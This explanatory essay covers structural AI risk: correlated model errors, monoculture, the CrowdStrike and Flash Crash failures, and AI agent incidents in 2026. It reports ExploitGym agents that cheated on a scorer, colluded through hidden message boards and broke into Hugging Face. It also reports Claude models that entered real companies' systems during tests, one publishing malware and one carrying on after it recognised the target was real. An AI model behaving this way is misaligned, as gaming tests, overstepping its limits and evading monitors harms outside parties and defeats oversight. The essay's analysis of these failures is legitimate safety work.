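Choosing another developer's model may only partly protect a company from monoculture, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on a leaderboard called Helm, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a site where developers share models, they did so 42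 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend has continued, switching developers does less to avoid shared errors as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked them independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent received none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, the figure would have been 75 per cent. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake.

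The disadvantages of monoculture were less clear when each firm could hire only one person. Firms made the best hires when they all used the latest models, because those models' accuracy mattered more than the similarity of their errors. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked more, because the same few people received many offers and could choose among them.

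Models that make similar errors are also less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. A developer that uses one AI system to check another may therefore miss faults that both systems share.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, doubt that such figures measure monoculture. (Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim's study, and Manish Raghavan on the hiring model.) Two unrelated models will both fail the hardest questions in a test, just as two students who have never met would. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement on the two leaderboards shrank, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

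But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question counted as hard if most models got it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, this method labels the questions in it as hard, and the results won't show the monoculture. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors looked almost unrelated. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that some monoculture remains in the HuggingFace data, where models with a common origin form clusters, and that the Helm data are inconclusive.

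A hospital that wants a second model as a backup needs to know how often both models will fail together, whatever the reason. To reduce those failures, it also needs to know their cause. A model with different training might not have a blind spot that the first two share, but if the question is hard, that model could also fail.

For copies of one model, the loss of independence is larger. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between the errors of agents running on the same model averaged 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

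N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a market of ten agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single agent 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. A company that asks ten copies of a model for advice has therefore bought little more than one opinion.

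### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known recent common-cause failure involved ordinary security software. On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its Falcon program. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, the update contained a rule that needed 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon crashed when it tried to read the missing one, and because it runs deep inside the operating system, the whole computer crashed too.

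Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. But many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. A fault that affects a small share of computers can therefore do a lot of damage if they belong to organisations that many others rely on.

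CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The main argument for shared systems is that one team can find a fault and correct it for everyone, as happened here. Ten separate products might have had ten faults, some at companies too small to find them. A developer that hosts its own AI model can also withdraw a faulty update for all its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users excessively.

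Correcting a fault doesn't always undo the harm. Computers that had already crashed often couldn't download CrowdStrike's fix, so staff had to repair many of them by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage by sending the update to a small group of customers first, so the outage doesn't count as a structural harm under the one-actor test. The risk of another such outage is more structural, because each customer has good reasons to buy a leading product and every security company is under pressure to send out updates quickly to keep up with attackers.

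Releasing updates in stages gives customers much of the protection they would get from using different products, without having to do so. If 1 per cent of customers receive an update first and it crashes their computers at once, the supplier can stop it before it reaches the other 99 per cent. Staging doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden until something rare sets it off, such as a message that makes a model ignore its instructions, because by then every customer has the faulty version.

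Only real differences between systems help against such faults. These differences cost money, but they need not make the systems less accurate. According to research reviewed in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), for many tasks developers can build several equally accurate models that give different results for the same person. A hospital that runs two models has to pay for both and decide which result to use when they differ.

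### When trouble feeds on itself

A fault can spread from one company to another even when they have nothing in common. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why small faults become disasters in some systems. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so directly, or with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

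Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have a serious accident, however careful the staff are, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions. Other researchers have replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have few disasters despite running fast, hazardous operations. AI could make systems more complex and more tightly coupled, because AI systems can respond to one another faster than people can follow. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* gives the example of an electricity grid run by many AI systems, in which one mistake could cause a widespread blackout.

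A simple calculation shows how coupling turns a small shock into a large one. Suppose that bad news lowers the price of a share by x, and trading programs react by selling, which lowers the price by a further g × x. They react to that fall too, which lowers it by g² × x, and so on. If g is below 1, the falls add up to

x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g).

If g is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and prices keep falling until something outside the loop stops them, such as buyers who think the share is cheap.

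How much one company can do about this depends on how strong the feedback is. The next table assumes that ten firms contribute equally to the feedback and that the first fall is 1 per cent.

| Feedback from ten firms | Total fall | Total fall if one firm stops reacting |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 2% | 1.8% |
| g = 0.9 | 10% | 5.3% |
| g = 1.5 | no limit | no limit |

One firm's restraint changes little when feedback is weak, though there is also little damage to prevent. If feedback is very strong, the other nine firms are enough to cause a collapse. A single firm can make a large difference only when g is close to 1, and no firm is likely to know that it is.

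The formula leaves out how long each round takes, which is where software makes the most difference. If g is 1.1, the fall after 25 rounds is more than ten times the size of the first. People who react once a day would take almost a month to reach that point and would have many chances to stop, while programs that react once a second would take less than half a minute.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The two federal agencies that regulate the markets, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It began with the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows 500 large American companies:

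- At 2.32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9 per cent of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and were soon holding about 3,300.
- Between 2.41 and 2.44, these traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. Few other buyers appeared, and the high-frequency traders began to pass contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold faster.
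- In the 14 seconds before 2.45.27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
- At 2.45.28, the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

The fund's 9 per cent rule shows how g can rise above 1. If each contract the program sold led to 12 trades, the program would respond by selling another 1.08 contracts (0.09 × 12). It could sell no more than its order of 75,000 contracts, but that was enough to do a lot of damage.

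The trouble spread to individual shares, where many firms' programs stopped trading because prices were moving strangely. With few offers left, more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60 per cent above or below the prices of moments before, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined how each group of traders behaved in the E-Mini market and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. Their programs, which were harmless on other days, helped to spread the crash without malfunctioning.

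The mutual fund company could probably have prevented the crash by setting a minimum price. It had once sold the same number of contracts over more than five hours. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and the American authorities said he had contributed to the crash. The crash itself may therefore not have been structural. But even if the company or Sarao had behaved better that day, the high-frequency programs would still have been trading when the next careless order came.

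### Trading halts and financial regulators

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and then all sell in a crisis. It added that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The committee presented both as possibilities, not as things it had observed.

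Regulators have better evidence of firms relying on the same suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms named their outside providers of AI models, and the top three accounted for 44 per cent of the mentions, up from 18 per cent in 2022. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, also pointed to this concentration in October 2025. It found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked much of the data they needed.

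Trading halts are the strongest evidence that people can control fast feedback. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to return. In March 2020, falling prices triggered 15-minute halts across the American stock market on four days, and trading resumed each time. But a badly designed halt can add to the feedback. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator suspended the rule within a week.

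A stock exchange can stop trading because every order passes through it, but AI agents often have no such central point. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who can intervene. A company can shut down a system in which it controls every agent. If several companies' agents share a platform, the companies have to agree in advance on who may stop them. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

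In that last setting, monoculture could be useful. If most of the agents in a runaway loop used one developer's hosted model, the developer could stop them by suspending access to it, but every hospital and bank that relied on the model would also lose it at once.

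## Which AI incidents so far were structural?

OpenAI had this kind of control over its own agents in July 2026, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do and launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone.

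At OpenAI's request, researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. These figures are approximate, partly because the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

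The Hugging Face incident began with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

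### Who could have stopped the attack?

No single agent was essential to the attack. The agent closest to a ringleader handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. But more than 50 agents had joined the message board before it arrived, and a different agent found the way into Hugging Face that hundreds of others then copied. Without it, the attack would probably have been slower and less organised, but might well have happened anyway.

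The agents also weakened one another's restraint. OpenAI reports that one agent recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and looked for things that might be useful to the group. The attack looks structural if we count each agent as an actor.

The result changes if we count models instead. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, and nearly all the rest to one internal research model. By Shah and colleagues' definition, a harm isn't structural if better alignment of one system would have prevented it. Better training of the internal model would have changed every agent that ran on it, so it would probably have prevented most of the attack.

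It changes even more clearly if we count companies. OpenAI owned every agent, and it had several chances to stop them:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an earlier message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI's technical report records that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
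- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew of, but the leaders of the response did not realise how important the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. The attack on Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

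OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after another alert. Its monitoring had failed to warn the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

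The attack would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the tests stopped after 5 July, so it was not a structural harm by the one-actor test. Hugging Face and the designers of ExploitGym could also have helped. The agents would have got less far without the flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, and many would have had less reason to cheat if ExploitGym's designers had not included impossible tasks by mistake.

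The risk of similar attacks is harder to classify as structural or not. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Once they do, perfect containment at OpenAI will remove only OpenAI's share of the risk, as in the example of the ten developers. The July attack is relevant to that risk because it shows what a large group of agents with one owner can do, but it provides no evidence about how agents with different owners would behave together.

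### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open.

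All six runs used test environments that belonged to Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. Meta soon confirmed a similar breach, which a spokesperson blamed on a "misconfiguration by Irregular" (Willison, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test that was also run by Irregular, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also reached outsiders in Irregular's tests. OpenAI has said that this was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

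| Developer and date | Who ran the test | Whose systems the models entered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Irregular | Three organisations |
| Google, May | Irregular | Three companies |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Irregular | One company |
| OpenAI, separate from the Hugging Face attack | Irregular | At least one organisation |
| OpenAI, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform |

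It is unclear who ran the test behind a fourth Anthropic incident, which the company disclosed in September.

The Next Web (2026) called the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta one story about a "single point of failure". The phrase describes Irregular's tests well, but The Next Web also applied it to the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own test environment and had a different cause.

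The breaches in Irregular's tests were a common-cause failure. The developers had trained their models separately, but this gave little protection because they had all hired the same tester. An Irregular spokesperson said that Google had the same problem as the other developers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). In one of Anthropic's incidents and one of Google's, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real one.

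The shared supplier doesn't make these breaches structural. Irregular could have prevented all of them by closing the connection. Each developer could also have protected itself. Anthropic lists steps it might have taken, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs as they ran. If Anthropic alone had made those checks, it would have had every reason to tell Irregular about the results, though the other developers' models would still have entered outside systems if it hadn't. Anthropic did tell Irregular on 27 July, and the problem was soon over. Irregular informed all the affected developers in late July and has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

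The models did behave differently once inside. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs, and carried on each time. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't. It then published malicious software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, and Google says that Gemini stopped before doing further damage in each of its three cases. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents, but they suggest that better training can limit the damage from a shared fault, even if it doesn't remove the fault.

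The case is structural in one respect, since a developer has little to gain from reporting a breach. It suffers the embarrassment, while much of the benefit goes to competitors, who learn what to check. Meta confirmed its breach after The Information, a news site, reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Google notified the authorities but saw no need for a public announcement, because it thought its safety checks had worked. The public learned of the May breaches four months later from the Wall Street Journal. If one developer became more open, the others would still have the same reason to keep quiet. Yet one company's openness helped a great deal here, since Anthropic might not have looked for its own breaches if OpenAI hadn't published first.

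### The AI Security Institute's tests

In July 2026, agents also reached outsiders on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. Dubach reports that OpenAI described the incident involving its own models as separate from the Hugging Face attack, as it did with the Irregular incident.

The institute could have prevented the agents' contact with outsiders by disconnecting them from the live internet or limiting the sites they could contact, so the incident does not count as structural under the one-actor test. However, Anthropic points out that internet access can make a test more realistic, and it wants a wider discussion of how to weigh that benefit against the danger.

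This case is useful mainly because the institute doesn't sell AI models. Commercial rivalry may lead a company to cut its safety checks short, but agents can reach outsiders even when the tester isn't competing for customers. So not every containment failure is a sign of an AI race.

### Moltbook

The agents in the tests each answered to one organisation at a time, whereas those on Moltbook belonged to many different people. Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are supposed to watch. By the time of *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), its homepage claimed 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, or about half a post and four comments per agent. Many of the agents also work as personal assistants or programmers, so a bad habit picked up on Moltbook could affect their owners.

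*MoltNet* (2026) tracked 148,000 of these agents for a month. Like people, they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of the communities they posted in, and enforced those norms on others. But they engaged little with each other's arguments or emotions, and they often didn't behave like the characters they claimed to be. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that the network of contacts resembled a human one overall, with short chains linking most members, but that the exchanges might be only a "thin simulacrum" of human ones.

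Shared norms are one way structural harm could arise. If thousands of agents adopted a dangerous practice because other agents rewarded it, retraining one of them would change almost nothing. Some other dangers are less likely because the conversations are shallow. Agents that seldom reply to each other can't easily argue one another into extreme positions, though votes could still push them all in the same direction.

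It is also uncertain how much of this behaviour came from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop. But according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the site did little or nothing to check whether an agent or a person ran an account. Wiz, a security company cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), found an exposed database with millions of the keys that programs use to identify themselves, and called Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". Even an agent that posts without help may be following its owner's instructions to start an argument or promote a product. The studies therefore can't establish how much of what the accounts did the agents would have done by themselves.

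The measurements describe the agents' behaviour but don't establish a large harm to which we could apply the one-actor test. The exposed database was dangerous, but it was one company's mistake, and that company could have prevented it. Moltbook shows that very large groups of agents with different owners already exist and that their behaviour can converge, but not that such a group has caused a structural harm. Meta bought the site in March 2026, so one company can now change its rules or close it, although the agents' owners could send them elsewhere.

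### What incident reports leave out

By early October 2026, nobody had publicly documented a large failure in which AI agents from several companies caused harm by interacting. The Flash Crash comes closest, but the trading programs involved were far simpler than today's agents.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely it is that someone would have noticed. Suppose you begin by thinking there is an even chance that such a failure has happened, and let r be the probability that someone would have recorded it. If you then find no record, the chance that it happened anyway is

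(1 − r) / (2 − r).

A blackout or a market crash would be hard to miss. If we start with a 50 per cent chance that such a harm has happened, and it would have had a 90 per cent chance of being recorded, then finding no record lowers the chance that it happened to about 9 per cent. But if the harm consists of slightly higher prices for millions of people, its chance of being recorded might be only 10 per cent, and finding no record lowers the chance that it happened only to 47 per cent. The 90 and 10 per cent figures are invented. The lack of records is therefore good evidence that no sudden and obvious disaster has happened, but very weak evidence against slow or scattered harm.

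The format of incident reports keeps r low for that second kind of harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, sorts the companies in each incident by role, such as developer or deployer. Its entry *Meta AI Model Reportedly Exploited Security Vulnerability in Real Third-Party Service* (2026) lists Meta as both, even though the fault lay in Irregular's test environment. Sorting by role works well enough when one company's system harmed someone, but much less well for a case like the overbooked restaurants, where the harm came from many assistants at once.

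Public records can also make one cause look like several. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. It filed Anthropic's breaches under OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and Meta's under a separate heading, so counting entries would not reveal that the two companies had used the same tester. Meta's breach seems to have two entries, both dated 6 August and both with summaries written by AI. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's internal systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred.

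Some breaches never reach incident databases because nobody notices them. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the intrusion. Anthropic found it only by searching old records, which it could do because it held the records of every run. If a harm arose between the agents of five companies, each company would have only its own part of the evidence, which might not look suspicious on its own.

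Investigators may also stop before they reach the structural causes. Greenblatt explains that the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but left out whether the company's safeguards worked and how well it investigated the attack. So the investigators couldn't establish whether pressure to keep up with competitors influenced the decision to resume testing on 7 July. In the Uber case, the reasons for switching off the brake pointed to a structural risk, rather than the car's behaviour.

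METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, The Decoder reports. METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Investigators would ask what motives led an agent to misbehave, and how its training and conditions of use had produced those motives. Better logs would make it easier to catch another Hugging Face attack early, but each log would still cover only one company's agents. If two companies' agents together drove up a price, each log would show an agent setting prices for its owner. To find the harm, someone would have to compare the logs or start from the prices, as the economists who studied German petrol stations did.

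## Why does the comparison with a nuclear bomb break down?

Comparing AI with nuclear technology suggests remedies such as inspectors, treaties and controls on raw materials, but these suit AI less well when the harm comes from many companies going about their ordinary business. Governments designed them for a discrete technology risk, where the danger lies in a device or material that an authority can find and lock up. AI does resemble nuclear technology in other ways, since both could do harm on an enormous scale, both have civilian and military uses, and powerful states compete over both.

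Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover four areas:

- **The early years of a new technology.** Several works study the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, and Toby Ord concludes that AI developers can't leave safety work until just before they have a powerful system, because rivals would learn the key ideas and be close behind.
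- **Rivalry between states.** Some works adapt deterrence to AI. Another proposes "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", in which member states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and keep chips from countries that stayed outside.
- **International institutions.** Many works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, though most of them also stress how badly the model fits.
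- **Safety rules within one country.** These works mostly look at nuclear power. One recommends that developers should have to show that certain risks are below a fixed threshold, as nuclear operators do.

Only some of these comparisons are with a bomb. Regulating nuclear power stations is much closer to regulating AI, because both involve overseeing companies that run useful but dangerous machines. Hatz also finds that scholars tend not to describe overall competition over AI as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they see a possible arms race in its military uses.

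### Bomb and AI, point by point

Hatz's review mentions several of the differences below. The last column is an inference from them.

| | Nuclear bomb | AI | Assumption of nuclear policy that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One | Thousands, mostly civilian | A ban on the dangerous thing leaves the useful things alone |
| Makers | Nine states | Many companies in several countries | Governments already control every maker |
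| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, above all for training | Nobody can get the weapon without the input |
| Visible moment of use | An explosion | Often none | Everyone will know when the danger is real |
| Harm in normal operation | Little while the bomb is in storage | Shared errors, higher prices, rushed releases | Preventing use prevents most of the harm |
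| Counting and inspection | Inspectors can count warheads and weigh fuel | Anyone with the file can copy a model | Fewer weapons mean less danger |
| Cost of giving it up | Military power and prestige | Lost output in most industries | A state can give it up and otherwise carry on as before |

For structural risk, the row on normal operation matters most. A bomb in storage does little direct harm, so nuclear policy tries to stop people from using it, stealing it or setting it off by accident. But ten hospitals can all misread the same scans while using a model exactly as its developer intended, and an official who was waiting for somebody to "use" AI in the way a general uses a bomb would see nothing to prevent. (Nuclear danger has a structural side too, since deterrence and false alarms depend on how states react to one another, but a comparison with the bomb itself leaves this out.)

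Counting fails for two reasons, the first of which is practical. One of the works that Hatz reviews draws on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and argues that inspectors will need technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. An inspector can measure a missile, but a language model that writes fraudulent emails may be the same file as one that writes sales emails.

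The second reason is that having fewer AI developers may not be safer. Suppose a treaty reduced their number from ten to two. In most versions of the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, each competitor takes fewer risks when there are fewer of them. But every hospital and bank would then depend on one of two models, so a single fault could affect half of them at once. Cutting the number of warheads involves a much weaker trade-off of this kind, or none.

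A state can also give up a bomb without giving up much else. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, and its farms and factories kept working as before. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith suggests that cars are a better comparison for AI. A driver can commit mass murder with a car, but a country that restricted cars as tightly as guns would devastate its economy. Smith thinks that AI agents will soon be more dangerous than any gun, and that denying them to the public would also lose large productivity gains.

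The lack of a visible moment of use affects politics more than engineering. Hatz notes that many writers contrast the disagreement over AI's dangers with the reaction to Hiroshima. In the years around the bombing, leading politicians seriously considered ideas that would normally have sounded extreme, such as the Baruch Plan for international control. Smith expects governments to treat AI agents as weapons only after somebody has used one in a terrible attack, just as few people saw airliners as weapons before September 2001. A small rise in everyone's rent probably couldn't change minds in the same way.

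### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Who controls AI makers became a practical question in early 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the American military, but would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. According to Anthropic, the government had never applied that label to an American company before.

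In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson explained why a state might act this way. He began with a January remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and took the comparison literally. Nuclear weapons restrict what the United States can do to a country that has them, which is why it could bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI becomes that powerful, a company that controls it and sets terms for the army is building a rival centre of power. Thompson concluded that unless Anthropic leaves the final decisions to the government, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

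Thompson added that he did not want Anthropic destroyed and that current models are obviously not powerful enough to rival the American military. His argument is about what will happen if Amodei's predictions come true.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in *IV. The Project* (2024), part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI much smarter than people to be "more like nukes than the internet", and thought it insane to suppose that the government would let a start-up develop it. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote. He argued that private companies couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command that much power. He predicted that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, with the leading developers merged into it more or less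 voluntarily.

Part of Aschenbrenner's case is about a structural risk. He fears that competition would push all the developers to race through the most dangerous period, when they might need to give up some of their lead to solve safety problems. A merged project would end that race within the United States, but the race with China, which he wants America to win, would continue. He also expects companies to sell civilian versions once the danger has passed, so hospitals could still share a faulty model and shops could still use software that learned to keep prices high.

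Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, illustrates the argument by imagining that a private company has the only atomic bombs in 1945. The company offers President Truman one with a switch that disarms it over cities, but puts no such limit on the bombs it keeps. Torenberg argues that anyone who objects to government control of AI should explain why somebody else deserves that power.

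Torenberg's story depends on Truman having only one company to buy the bomb from. The Pentagon had another AI company to turn to when Hegseth acted against Anthropic, since OpenAI announced that same day that it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work.

This problem is worse for Thompson because he also believes that many companies have strong reasons to build powerful models, that the technology will therefore spread, and that openly available models make the world safer. If he is right, destroying Anthropic would do little to keep the power in government hands.

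Smith, who sides with Thompson, replies that several private owners of superhuman AI would be no better than one, since the world would then belong to a small group of warlords. This is a good reply if each company's AI could defeat an army. But it is a reason to have one rule for all the companies, and little reason to punish one of them.

A simpler argument for the Pentagon's position doesn't involve the bomb. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, sided with Anthropic in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), but wrote that in Hegseth's place he would probably have refused the contract too. He reasoned that an army shouldn't depend on a supplier that can cut it off during a war, whether the supplier sells AI or satellite links. He objected that the government, besides refusing to buy from Anthropic, had tried to ruin it.

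Courts have ruled on the simpler question of whether one company, Anthropic, is a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

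The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The same reasoning would cover a radio that might switch itself off in battle, so the ruling doesn't settle whether AI resembles a nuclear weapon. Morse (2026) wrote in November that the full court would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*. A think tank that supports the Pentagon has made an argument similar to Thompson's in the case, citing Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

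### Is AI more like industrialisation?

Patel rejects the nuclear comparison for two reasons. A bomb "does one thing", while AI is closer to industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. And because several companies can build advanced AI, the government does not have to buy it from any one of them. Industrialisation also gave the world bombers, poison gas and eventually nuclear weapons, but free countries responded by restricting particular weapons, not by giving the state command of every factory. Patel would do the same with AI by banning specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and passing laws to stop governments from using it for mass surveillance.

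Patel's calculation about surveillance shows how dangerous an ordinary use of AI can be. America has about 100 million security cameras. If an AI model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units developers charge by), it processes about 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year. At 10 cents per million tokens, that costs about $30 billion. He assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, which would bring the cost to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. A model that describes camera pictures is useful to shops and museums, and nobody would list it as a weapon.

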